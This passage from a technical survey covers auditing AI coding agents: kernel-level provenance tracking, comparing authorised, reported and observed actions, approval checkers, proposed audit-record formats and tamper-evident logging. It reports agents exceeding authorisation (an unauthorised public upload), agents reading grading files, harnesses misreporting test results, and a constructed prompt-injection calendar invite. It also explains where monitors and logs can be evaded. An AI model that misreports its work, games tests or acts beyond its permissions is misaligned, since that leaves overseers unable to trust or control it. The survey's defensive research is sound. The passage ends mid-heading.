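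| `report.sh` starts `sort` | Nothing |
| `sort` reads `data.csv` | `sort` |
| `sort` ends | `report.sh` |
| `report.sh` writes `summary.txt` | `summary.txt` |

The result is correct, because the summary depends on data the agent downloaded. Agent-Warden needs the fourth rule to get this result because `sort` passes its output to the script through a pipe, a direct channel between two processes, which Agent-Warden does not yet track. The rule assumes that a parent process uses whatever its child produced.

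Cui and colleagues tested a similar chain, in which an agent's script wrote and renamed a file and an unrelated script later read it. They ran the test 30 times for each combination of two ways of storing the marks and two types of processor, and all 120 runs produced the expected graph. They had also installed Langfuse, which traces the agent from inside its own software. Its record contained nothing of what the unrelated script did, which they fairly attribute to where they had installed it.

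This is good evidence that the rules work as intended, but all 120 runs used the same scenario. The researchers checked each graph for the links they expected and did not report how many false links the rules would create on a machine where other people were working.

Agent-Warden's measured overhead ranged from 0.2% to 1.1% on an x86-64 machine and was 3.5% on a slower ARM machine. These figures come from 90 rounds of an artificial workload that started programs and read, wrote and renamed files, with no model involved. They are not directly comparable to AgentLoupe's because Agent-Warden, unlike AgentLoupe, does not capture or reassemble messages.

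Marks can disappear before an auditor needs them. Agent-Warden attaches a file's mark to the kernel's in-memory data on the file. The kernel may discard this data when memory runs short, and a restart always erases it. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in eBPF maps, which a restart would also erase. If the developer's machine restarted at 14:30, the tests would still run at 15:00, but without the label. Both systems send their events to a program outside the kernel, so an auditor who has kept those events can find the earlier write to `daily.sh` and restore the link by hand.

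### When everything seems to come from the agent

Suppose `report.sh` then writes the developer's timesheet, which has nothing to do with `data.csv`. Agent-Warden's rules still mark the timesheet and every program that reads it. This is over-attribution, where labels spread until much of the machine's activity seems to be the agent's doing.

Security researchers call this problem dependency explosion. *HADES* (2024) explains that it arises in long-running processes because a cautious analyst must treat each input as a possible cause of every later output. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that the resulting graphs can have over a million links. It also cites a survey in which technical managers said a graph should ideally have 10 to 100 links.

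Cui and colleagues chose Agent-Warden's fourth rule knowing that it makes over-attribution more likely. A developer usually starts a harness from a terminal. When the harness exits, the rule as published would mark the terminal's shell, and every command the developer typed there afterwards would be attributed to the agent. The researchers also acknowledge that when a process has lost its original parent, the mark may go to a system process such as systemd. Systemd starts most services on a Linux machine, and any it started later would inherit the mark.

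One established remedy is to divide a long-running process into units of work, so that an input can affect only the outputs of its own unit. According to *ProPatrol* (2018), earlier methods usually needed changes to the program or notes from its developers to find the boundaries. Agents are easier to divide because each new prompt to the model is a natural boundary. AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a new label and stores a reference to the old label. It blocks any transfer that would replace a newer label with an older one or bring in a label from another session, but it records the blocked transfer.

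AgentLoupe's users can also set labels to expire, or they can exclude certain processes and files. Either setting can remove true links along with false ones. If labels expired after 30 minutes, the 15:00 test run would have no label. Cron received label 57 when it opened the schedule, so an unrelated job it started at 16:00 could also inherit the label. If the developer excluded cron, pytest would still get the label from `daily.sh`, but a job with no script of its own would lose its link to the agent.

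*ActPlane*, which uses labels to block forbidden operations, lets them accumulate in the same way. However, whoever wrote a rule can remove its labels, and a fresh subprocess can start without the inherited ones. Removing labels makes sense for blocking, because a process with too many labels could not do legitimate work, but it suits an audit poorly because the labels are the evidence. *ActPlane* also did not test removal, since none of the 607 policies it translated used it. An audit log should instead keep every transfer and note which rule produced it, so that the auditor can filter the graph later. A link through direct lineage deserves more confidence than one through a file, and a link from Agent-Warden's fourth rule deserves less than either.

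### Parallel calls and shared services

Many models can request several tool calls in one reply. *W&D* (2026) describes this as a way to save time and money, and *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces instructions that tell a model it can issue read-only calls in parallel.

Suppose one reply requests both `pytest tests/api` and `pytest tests/ui`. The harness starts both commands together, and AgentLoupe would give them the same label. The command text can still distinguish them, and lineage can then assign each child process to the right pytest. This method fails if the two commands are identical. It also fails if the harness carries out the calls inside its own process, as it might for file reads, because the calls then have no separate branches in the process tree.

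Both test runs also save their failures to the same cache file. If the collector keeps only the file's latest label, the auditor cannot tell which run wrote what. The collector should therefore record every write with its process and time.

*AgentCgroup* separates shell calls more reliably, although its purpose is to manage memory. A small wrapper intercepts each Bash call and places it in its own cgroup. Child processes stay in the group after their parent exits, so a program left running in the background would remain tied to the call that started it. The group's name contains a process ID and a time, so the auditor would still have to match it to a tool call. The method also needs a new shell for each call. For an audit, the privileged collector should create the groups, because whoever assigns processes to groups controls which call they are attributed to.

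The harness's report of when a call ended is a poor substitute for such a group. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that a background task's id refers to a wrapper around the process. The harness can therefore report that it has stopped a task while the process is still running. An auditor who stopped attributing events to the call at the reported time would treat the process's later events as unexplained.

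Events from shared background services are even harder to link to a tool call. If the agent asks a database server to delete some rows, the server's process makes the change. Lineage would not connect that change to the agent, because the server's process started long before the agent did. AgentLoupe would pass the label to the server over the socket, but the server may be handling requests from the developer's own programs at the same time, and its later work for other programs could carry the label too. Tool servers and the service that runs Docker containers present the same difficulty.

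When one process works for several clients, tracking processes alone cannot show which client caused an event. The server's own log may help if it records which client made each request. A simpler solution is to give the agent its own copy of the service, in its container or under its own account, so that everything the copy does is for the agent. *HADES* uses a related idea on networks of Windows machines, dividing activity by sign-in session. The separate agent sessions that Microsoft is introducing could support the same approach on a single computer.

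### Passing an identifier from the harness

Much of this work would be unnecessary if every process carried the id of its tool call. Anthropic's Claude Code comes close with an optional tracing label, stored in the environment variable `TRACEPARENT`, which Linux collectors can read. Aqua Security's *sched_process_exec* describes a Tracee event that records a new program's environment variables and arguments. An auditor could then use the label to join the tool call's record directly to the process's record, even when parallel calls run identical commands.

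Either record can end up without the variable's identifier. By default, Claude Code omits the variable when an organisation routes model traffic through a proxy at a custom address, and an administrator has to set another option to restore it. An auditor who follows Dai and colleagues' advice and adds a logging proxy could therefore lose the identifier without noticing. Anthropic also warns that if the export of trace data fails, the agent keeps running and by default reports no error. The kernel record would then contain an identifier that matches nothing in the harness's trace data.

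The larger problem is still that the harness chooses the value, so a faulty harness could attach one call's id to another call's process, or attach no id. Any program in between can also change the variable before it starts its own children. OpenTelemetry requires the code that carries these values to treat them as opaque text, so that code doesn't check whether they are correct.

The identifier is still worth collecting if the auditor treats it as a claim by the harness and checks it against the other evidence. Suppose a process carries the id of the call that requested `pytest`, but the kernel recorded `git push`. Either the label is wrong or the harness ran something else, and both possibilities deserve investigation. If the command, process lineage and time all match the call, the identifier makes the link more precise. If the harness record and the kernel's events conflict, the identifier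 cannot establish which is correct, because the harness supplied it.

A stronger design would move the labelling out of the harness. The logging proxy already receives each tool call and its id directly from the model provider. A privileged broker could take the command from the proxy, start it in a new cgroup and record the id with the cgroup's name. If the harness started a program any other way, its process would be outside these groups, and the auditor could see that immediately. None of the systems described here works this way, and harness developers would have to let the broker start commands.

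## Comparing observed actions with authorised ones

Linking a system event to a tool call shows an auditor where the event came from, but not whether anyone had allowed it. To check that, the auditor needs an authorisation record, which lists who allowed the action, for which agent, within what limits and for how long.

Comparing an agent's actions with those authorised requires a record of the authorisation, which agents' logs seldom contain. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an earlier study that replayed existing agent logs through software that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the software could not check a rule such as "ask before deleting" and could only flag types of action that looked risky.

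In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe three possible outcomes of checking a rule against a log: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log is insufficient to tell. They note that the outcome is always the third if the rule depends on a field that the log doesn't store, however many events the log contains. An organisation therefore has to choose the fields before the run, because nobody can add a missing one, such as an approval, to the evidence afterwards.

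### What the authorisation record contains

Suppose the developer now asks the agent to fix a failing test. The organisation lets the agent run the test suite and edit one folder, `/work/src`. Its authorisation record might look like this:

| Field | Value in the example | What an auditor could not decide without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The developer | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Agent | The coding agent, session 88 | Whether this agent or another one had the permission |
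| Tool | Shell and file editor | Whether the permission also covered, say, a database |
| Arguments | `pytest` for the shell, any text for the editor | Whether the agent requested the command that somebody approved |
| Limits | Write only to `/work/src` and the caches of Python and pytest; pytest may start Git; no network | Whether the command's effects stayed within bounds |
| Expiry | 11:00, or the end of the session if earlier | Whether the permission was still in force |
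| Policy version | 12 | Which rules applied that day |
| Approver | A standing rule set by the team's lead | Who or what made the decision |

The record also needs its own identifier and the time of writing.

The principal and the approver are often the same person, but they need separate fields because a manager, a fixed rule or another model may give the approval. Many organisations could not fill in even the principal field. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

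An expiry time is a crude limit because a permission can outlast the task it was meant for. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a call that is valid as the first step of a task but not as the fiftieth. Shah and Kathrotia would also record how many times the agent has used each approval, so that an auditor can see that a one-time approval to delete a file does not cover a second deletion.

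### Why the harness should not write it

A component outside the harness, such as the privileged broker that starts the trace, should write the authorisation record before the action begins. Anyone writing it afterwards can fit the permission to whatever the agent did. A record written in advance also survives a crash halfway through the command.

Shah and Kathrotia keep approvals in a store that the agent cannot modify. The harness writes to that store, so it can also approve its own mistakes, and they leave a compromised harness out of scope. Their design is reasonable for finding out why an agent went wrong, but it would not help an auditor who doubts the harness.

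Standing rules are easy to keep outside the harness because an administrator can store them before the run. Approvals given during the run are harder to keep outside it because the harness usually displays the prompt and passes on the answer. A faulty harness could show the developer one command and run another, or record an approval that the developer never gave. The broker would have to display its own prompt to rule this out. Otherwise, the auditor should treat the approval as a report from the harness.

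### Three sets and seven combinations

With the authorisation record, an auditor can extend the earlier two-way reconciliation to three sets: the actions somebody authorised, the actions the harness reported and the actions in the system trace. An action in at least one set falls into one of 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations.

| Authorised | Reported | Observed | What it suggests | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
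| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary work | None needed, though the harness may still misstate the result |
| Yes | Yes | No | The harness reported something that did not happen | The tool ran on another machine, the command was built into the shell, or the collector lost events |
| Yes | No | Yes | The harness record is incomplete | The event is a routine effect of a reported command |
| Yes | No | No | Nobody used the permission | The agent found another way, or the user cancelled |
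| No | Yes | Yes | The agent exceeded its limits openly | The limits were too narrow, or nobody stored the approval |
| No | Yes | No | The harness refused a request, or invented one | The refusal worked as intended |
| No | No | Yes | Something happened that nobody allowed or reported | The harness ran its own housekeeping, or attribution linked another program's event to the agent |

The three sets contain different kinds of things, so the table needs two conventions. An event counts as reported only if the harness record includes that particular effect. If the log has an entry for `pytest`, the start of pytest counts as reported, but the files it writes do not. The authorised set is in effect a rule, because permission to edit a folder covers endless possible edits, so the fourth row is useful only for specific approvals, such as permission to install one package.

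### Sorting one run

In the constructed example, the collector records program starts, file changes and connection attempts, and merges a process's repeated writes to the same file. It links 43 events to the agent. The harness record lists eight tool calls: four runs of `pytest`, three file edits and a request for `git push`. The developer had also given a one-time approval to install a package.

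| Authorised | Reported | Observed | Items | Contents | Needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | Three starts of pytest, two edits in `/work/src` | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | A fourth run of pytest | 1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 23 | Three starts of Git by pytest, six writes to pytest's cache, 14 compiled Python files | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | The unused approval to install a package | 0 |
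| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | An edit to `README.md`, outside the folder | 1 |
| No | Yes | No | 1 | The request for `git push`, which the harness refused | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 14 | Twelve Git commands run by the harness itself, one write by pytest to `tests/expected.json`, one connection attempt by pytest | 2 |

Software can check the twelve Git commands against a list of the harness's known housekeeping, which leaves four items for a person.

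The missing test run is the most urgent to investigate because the harness reported "7 passed" for it. The auditor should first check whether the collector lost events at that time. If the trace contains other events from the same few seconds and no sign of lost ones, the run probably never happened.

The write to `expected.json` is less obvious. The third run of pytest ended with exit code 0, so the tests passed, but during that run pytest rewrote the file of expected results. Some test suites have a setting that regenerates this file, and a developer may have left it on. Either way, the tests were then comparing the program with its own output, so the pass is weak evidence that the program works correctly.

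The connection attempt may come from a test that calls a web service, which the auditor can check from the address and the test code. The edit to `README.md` probably takes a minute to resolve, because the agent reported it and the auditor only has to decide whether the limits were too narrow.

Comparing only the harness record and the system trace would have left 37 unreported events to explain. The authorisation record accounts for 23 of them and the housekeeping list for another twelve. The two-way comparison also would not have flagged the edit to `README.md`, because both records contain it. These numbers are invented to illustrate the method and do not show how well it would work on real runs.

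### What an approved command can do

The main difficulty in comparing events with permissions is that an approved shell command names a program whose effects depend on other files, whereas an approved file edit specifies its own effect. For example, the organisation approved `pytest`, but nobody approved the write to `expected.json` that pytest made.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of the command `make clean && make`, which is meant to delete old build files and recompile a project. In one project, `clean` deletes only the `build` folder, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's Git history. Someone who approves the command from its text alone cannot tell which will happen.

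Harness developers know about the problem. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* reproduces the description of one harness's shell tool, which lists the tool's side effects as "anything the command does". The harness runs commands such as `git status` without asking and refuses others, such as `git push`. It does not track which files a command changed, and tells the model to run `git status` to find out.

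An approval is also weak evidence that anyone considered the effects. According to Wu and colleagues, Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but few people would read a project's build instructions before each click. A digital signature on the approval would prove that the holder of a key approved something, but not that a person understood and intended the specific effect, a distinction made by Surapani and colleagues.

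### Three ways to decide whether an event was authorised

An auditor can compare commands exactly, compare events with limits, or ask a second model to judge. Each method makes different mistakes.

| Method | False alarms | Missed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching of commands | The harness wraps the command or changes its quotation marks | The approved command has an unexpected effect in this project |
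| Limits on paths, programs and destinations | Legitimate work needs something that nobody listed | The harm stays within the limits, or comes from a combination of permitted steps |
| Judgement by a second model | The model finds a harmless action suspicious | The model misreads the task, or lacks evidence of the effects |

Exact matching is the easiest method to automate, but it is a poor test of authorisation. Comparing parsed commands avoids many false alarms, but it doesn't show what `make clean` will run. An organisation could store a hash of the build instructions with the approval to expose any later change to the instructions. It would also need hashes of every script those instructions call, and the approver would still have to know what the scripts do.

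**Limits** apply to effects, so they suit a system trace better. The write to `expected.json` broke a limit on paths even though the command was approved. Limits on destinations can be just as useful. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent had already found the correct data locally but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site without authorisation, solely to get a web address it could cite. A list of permitted destinations would have exposed the upload without anyone guessing the agent's motive.

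Bühler and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for fixed rules. Their system, AgentSpy, runs an agent in an isolated environment and records the system calls and network traffic of every process the agent starts. Its general rules, which prohibit actions such as reading private keys, detected four of the five attack categories tested. The rules raised no false alarms in 50 runs, but 50 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

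They also ran the Codex harness three times on each of 77 tasks, with three models. Among the tasks whose runs all passed the benchmark's tests, they found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of cases. In 7%, the agent had read the files used to grade it. Restricting the agent to certain paths could catch it reading grading files, but would miss unrelated activity within the permitted folders. Such activity may be harmless, which is another reason to flag it for review rather than treat it as a violation.

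Limits on single actions also miss harmful combinations. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a customer file and to send emails, but not to email that file. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the literature that limits an agent's total use of information based on its task. They rate this the least satisfied of their seven requirements. An auditor would have to look for such sequences separately, using the links between processes and files.

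Unlike a list of folders, a second model can take the task's purpose into account, but its accuracy depends heavily on what it is given to read. Claude Code's automatic mode uses a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' outputs. According to Wu and colleagues, Anthropic reports that this model missed 17% of real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

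Wu and colleagues instead give the model evidence of what the command did. Their system, Caper, works as follows:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the proposed command there under `strace`, with the network disabled, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It reduces the trace to a report of file changes, connection attempts, output and reads of protected files.
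4. A second model compares the report with the user's task.
5. If the model allows the command, the agent receives the output. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

In one recorded case, an agent ran a script named `check-deps.py`, apparently to check a project's dependencies. The trace showed that the script read a credentials file and then tried to connect to outside servers. Caper reduced 165 KB of trace to a 3.4 KB report, and the model blocked the command because it went beyond the scope of a dependency check.

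The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, contains 682 requests that can lead an agent to do harm, such as leaking a password. The second contains 102 dangerous tasks, in which the researchers hid harmful behaviour inside the tool the agent had to run. Each dangerous task is paired with a safe one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

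| Measure | Caper | Six existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| SABER tasks that ended in harm | 6.7% | 14.8% to 21.2% |
| Tasks with a hidden danger that ended in harm | 7.8% | 35.3% to 94.1% |

Caper blocked one of the safe twins (1.0%). Approval systems that judged only text tended to block both a dangerous command and its safe twin, as expected when their text is identical. Giving the model either predicted or observed effects reduced harm, but only observed effects reduced false blocking.

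This is strong evidence that a judge needs information about a command's effects. It is weaker evidence of how often Caper would err in practice, because the researchers built the second set of tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses, and each system attempted each task only once. The percentages also count harmful outcomes rather than wrong decisions, so they depend partly on which actions the agent took.

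Caper is meant to stop harm, but an auditor could make the same comparison after a run, using ETW or eBPF events instead of the `strace` report. The auditor would see the real effects, including those on the network, but could no longer undo them.

An audit probably works best if it applies limits first and uses a model only to rank what remains. In the example, fixed rules reduced 46 items to four, few enough for a person to read. A model would be more useful if a day's work left several hundred. The auditor should keep the model's verdict separate from the evidence, as with AgentSight's second model. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing the prompt and output of any model that performs a check, which would let an auditor examine a doubtful verdict later.

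### Where to make the decision

Surapani and colleagues compare six places where software could check a tool call against its permission, from a filter beside the model to the service that carries out the request. Checks closer to the file or service are harder for other software to bypass than checks closer to the model, but they have less information about the task and why the request arrived.

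In a constructed example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a sentence asking the assistant to email salary information to an outside address. A check inside the harness can deny the email without recognising the sentence as an attack, because the user authorised the assistant only to read the calendar. A check at the email service would have only a valid credential and an outside recipient to go on, so it would have to allow all such messages or none.

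Operating-system limits have a similar weakness. They can stop a process from opening a file but cannot determine whether sending a particular message served the user's task. The paper therefore recommends several layers of checks. For an audit, each layer should also log its decisions, including refusals.

### Proposed record formats

Several groups have proposed formats that include authorisation, but none has become a standard. The most relevant is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, proposed four types of record in May:

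| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals |
| Action | A tool or service call, recorded where it took effect |
| Delegation | Authority that one party passes to another, with its limits |
| Authorisation transition | A change in permissions, with the old state, the new state, the cause and the person or agent responsible |

The last type is the most useful addition to a conventional log. In the draft's example, a user's approval changes an agent's permission from reading a calendar to reading and writing it. An auditor can replay such changes to find out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. If the log stored only the latest permissions, an action taken before the user approved it would look authorised.

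Kühlewind and Birkholz revised the draft in September (*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, 2026). They kept the four types, extended the design beyond AI agents and added an option for each agent to run its own audit store. They acknowledge that this option places more trust in whoever operates the agent. That makes it worse than the earlier design for keeping an independent record.

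The draft rightly asks an auditor to compare recorded behaviour with both the user's intent and the permissions in force at the time, and it states that the agent is not trusted. But it is less clear about who writes the action records. Its overview assigns them to the agent, while a later passage requires tools to record requests as they received them, "not as reported by the Agent". An online calendar service could do that, but an ordinary shell keeps no such record, so on a developer's machine an ETW or eBPF collector would have to supply one.

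The draft's sample records also lack a policy version and the call's arguments, although the field names are only placeholders. The draft acknowledges that its design cannot help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude. It has no formal standing and expires in March 2027 unless renewed. The IETF declined a request for a meeting session on the work in July 2026, according to the history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026).

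Other drafts focus on the log's format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a JSON record with required fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and a trust level. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes audit records to show regulators that an agent's session followed its declared purpose. This version of Sato's draft was due to expire on 24 November 2026.

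*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers on agent security and lists five candidates for standardisation, two of which would help an auditor compare an agent's actions with its permissions. The first is a manifest that declares a tool's permissions, the data it may use and its network access, and the second is a trace that records the agent's decisions, the permissions it held and its tools' outputs. Together they would cover the authorised and reported sets but not the observed set, because a tool's output shows only what the tool returned. In the paper's example, an agent leaks a developer's credentials, but the logs contain only normal-looking tool calls.

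Nian and colleagues place more weight on checking permission at the time of the call. They tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and stores a signed record of the decision. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible beside the seconds a model takes to reply, so an organisation can write an authorisation record before every action with little delay. But Aegis examines the arguments of a call, so it would have the same difficulty with `make clean` as any other check on text.

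USC's *The Auditable AI Ecosystem*, a related project page, advises auditors to settle the policy, the scope, the records, their writers and the decision rule before reaching a verdict. Doing so would help with the three-way comparison, as it helped Dai and colleagues, who settled their exemptions before their third set of runs.

### What researchers have measured so far

No published study appears to have measured reported, observed and authorised actions together. Dai and colleagues compared what harnesses reported with what outside recorders captured, but did not include permissions. Bühler and colleagues compared system events with tasks and rules, and Wu and colleagues compared the effects of commands with the user's request, but neither study measured how often the harness's own record disagreed with both the observed and the authorised actions. Shah and Kathrotia tested their record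 format on 240 runs with deliberately introduced faults and report that it caught violations that ordinary tool logs missed, though the harness wrote those records too.

A suitable experiment would use ordinary tasks with permissions stored in advance and introduce a known number of discrepancies of each kind. The researchers could then count how many of these the comparison found, and how many harmless items it left for a person to review on each run. Whether anyone uses the method may depend on the second count. Four items after a short session are manageable, but an organisation with a thousand such sessions a day would have 4,000 to review.

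## Making the record resistant to tampering

Comparing authorised, reported and observed actions only works if each record still contains what its recorder first wrote. An auditor may open the records weeks after the run, when other people and programs have had access to the machine, so the auditor needs a way to check that the records haven't been altered before comparing them.

A log can be true, unaltered or complete without having the other two properties. If the harness writes "7 passed" when two tests failed, the log is false from the start, even if it passes its own hash check, as the false logs from the modified aider did. If somebody later changes pytest's exit code from 1 to 0 in the kernel's record, a log that was true has been altered. If the collector loses the exit event during a busy second, the log is incomplete, though every remaining entry may be true and unaltered.

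Cryptography mostly protects the second property. It can also reveal that someone removed entries after the recorder wrote them, but it cannot detect events that never reached the recorder.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

```
h(i) = H( h(i-1) || e(i) )
```

Here `e(i)` is the entry, `H` is the hash function, and `||` joins two pieces of data. Suppose entry 400 records that pytest exited with code 1. Changing the 1 to a 0 changes `h(400)`, which changes `h(401)` and every hash after it. An auditor who noted the latest hash on the day of the run can recompute the chain and find that the hash no longer matches. Deleting or reordering entries has the same effect.

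A hash chain, like a hash stored beside its file, does not protect against someone who can rewrite the whole log, unless someone else holds a hash from after the altered entry or creating valid entries requires a key the attacker lacks.

### Keys that change after each entry

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key, and nobody without the key can produce a valid one. But the logging machine needs the key to tag its entries, so an intruder who takes over the machine will find the key.

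Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, solved this for earlier entries by changing the key each time. The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps, slightly simplified here:

```
Y(j)   = H( Y(j-1), e(j) )              the hash chain
Z(j)   = MAC( A(j), Y(j) )              the tag, made with the current key
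A(j+1) = H( "Increment Hash", A(j) )    the next key
```

The machine then overwrites `A(j)`. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key, `A(0)`, and can calculate all the later ones from it. If an intruder takes control after entry 1,000, the only key left on the machine is `A(1001)`. Changing the exit code in entry 400 would require `A(400)`, which the intruder cannot calculate from `A(1001)` because a hash function cannot be run backwards. Cryptographers call this property forward security, or forward integrity when it concerns logs. Bellare and Yee studied it for secret-key methods in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001; first version 1998).

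The intruder can still delete entries. But a properly finished log ends with a closing entry, and the intruder lacks the key to write one earlier in the log. If a log has no valid closing entry, an auditor knows that something is missing, although a crash could also cause this.

The original scheme also encrypts each entry with its own key, which depends on the type of entry. An organisation could therefore let a reviewer read file events but not command lines, which may contain passwords. The reviewer could check that the entries were genuine but could not change them.

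Schneier and Kelsey noted that no method can protect entries written after an intruder takes control, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. They also noted that cryptography cannot prevent deletion, so preventing it requires write-once storage or a paper printout. Their scheme is unnecessary, they added, if the machine always has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine, because it can send each entry there instead.

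Anyone who holds `A(0)` can calculate every key and write a false log with valid tags. This matters for audits of agents because the scheme, although it protects the operator from an intruder, protects an auditor from the operator only if the operator never has `A(0)`.

### Short proofs from a tree

An auditor who wants to check one entry against a hash chain needs all the data between that entry and a hash they trust. In a log of a million entries, that might be half a million hashes. A tree makes the proof much shorter. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log:

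```
leaf = H( 0 || entry )
node = H( 1 || left || right )

                  root
              /          \
         N0-3              N4-7*
        /    \            /    \
    N0-1*    N2-3      N4-5    N6-7
    /  \     /  \      /  \    /  \
   e0  e1   e2  e3*   e4  e5  e6  e7
```

To prove that `e2` is in this log, the log's keeper supplies the entry and the three hashes marked with a star. The auditor hashes `e2`, combines it with the hash of `e3` to get `N2-3`, combines that with `N0-1` to get `N0-3`, and combines that with `N4-7` to get the root. If the result matches the root the auditor already had, `e2` is genuine. The auditor doesn't need to read the other seven entries.

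A proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and a tree with n entries has log₂(n) levels, rounded up. A proof for an entry in a log of a million therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a prototype that held 80 million events. Its proof for a randomly chosen event took about 3,100 bytes, whereas a hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average.

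Their design also lets an auditor check that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root, `N0-3`, when the log had four entries, and now receives a root for eight. The keeper supplies `N4-7`. If combining `N0-3` and `N4-7` gives the new root, the first four entries have not changed. Other log sizes need a few more hashes.

Crosby and Wallach trust the logger less than Schneier and Kelsey do. They assume it may be dishonest from the first entry. Because it signs every root itself, it could give two auditors roots for different versions of the log. To catch this, auditors have to exchange the roots they receive, and at least one of them has to be honest. The tree offers no protection without audits, because a logger that knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries under it.

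The same paper shows how to prove that a search result is complete. The recorder flags certain entries as it writes them, such as every file write outside `/work/src`. Each node of the tree stores whether anything below it has a flag, and the hashes cover these flags. The keeper can then return all the flagged entries and prove that the skipped branches contain none. An auditor could confirm they had seen every flagged write without downloading a day of system events. The proof covers only entries that reached the log and were flagged correctly.

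The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, including the signatures, and 10,500 when another machine computed them.

### Timestamps from outside

An operator who keeps both the log and its root can replace both. Anchoring prevents this by sending the root to an outside party, which records when it arrived. The party needs only the root, so it learns nothing about the entries. An anchor proves that a log with this root existed by the recorded time.

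Events that arrive after one anchor have no outside protection until the next. Their number is at most:

```
exposed events = events per second × seconds between anchors
```

If 500 events arrive each second and the collector anchors the log every 10 seconds, up to 5,000 events are exposed just before each anchor. Evolving keys reduce this exposure for an intruder but not for someone who holds the first key. Suppose the last anchor was at 14:00:00 and an intruder gains administrator rights at 14:00:07:

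| Events | Number | Could the intruder rewrite them unnoticed? | Could an operator with the first key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 14:00:00 | All earlier events | No | No |
| 14:00:00 to 14:00:07 | 3,500 | No, if the keys change after each entry | Yes |
| After 14:00:07 | Depends on the intruder | Yes, until the next anchor, and could write false entries at any time | Yes, until the next anchor |

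*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares several ways to anchor a log. The operator can sign a digest of the log, submit the root to a public append-only log, get a timestamp from a recognised authority, or write the root to a public blockchain. The paper favours the blockchain for disputes between organisations because it is the only option that doesn't require the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust.

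They measured the computing charge for 100 anchors on a test network and converted it to dollars at assumed prices. Each anchor would cost about $6.89 on the main Ethereum blockchain, but only about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. Anchoring every 10 seconds takes 8,640 anchors a day, which would cost nearly $60,000 on the main blockchain and about $20 on the cheaper network.

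Most organisations that audit their own agents probably do not need a blockchain. The paper says that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping authority or public log may be cheaper and simpler when both parties have already agreed on an auditor. The researchers did not build these alternatives, so their measurements do not show that a blockchain works better.

An operator can also delay an anchor to gain time to change the log, so an outside party has to watch for late or missing anchors.

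### Copies on another machine

An anchor cannot restore a deleted log. If the entries are gone, the root proves only that some log existed. Of these mechanisms, only copying entries to another machine as they arrive preserves their contents.

The copy has to be outside the control of the person it protects against. The collector's account on the second machine should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and a different administrator should run that machine. Otherwise, someone who takes over the first machine could use the same password to erase both logs. As with anchors, a longer delay before sending leaves more entries exposed.

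Where full copies are impractical, machines can store each other's hashes. Schneier and Kelsey describe a scheme in which one machine sends its current chain hash to another, which records it in its own log. An intruder would then have to alter both machines' logs consistently. This could suit a company with hundreds of developers' computers, but it would not stop an operator who controls them all.

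| Mechanism | True | Unaltered | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | No | Yes, if somebody else holds a later hash | Reveals entries removed before that hash |
| Evolving keys | No | Yes, for entries written before a break-in | Reveals removal of those entries |
| Tree | No | Yes, if somebody else holds the root | Can prove that a search of the log left nothing out |
| Outside timestamp | No | Yes, for entries before the timestamp, even against the operator | Reveals removal of those entries |
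| Copy elsewhere | No | Yes, for entries already sent | Preserves those entries |

The first column is the same throughout because no seal tests an entry against the world.

### Nitro: the kernel writes and signs

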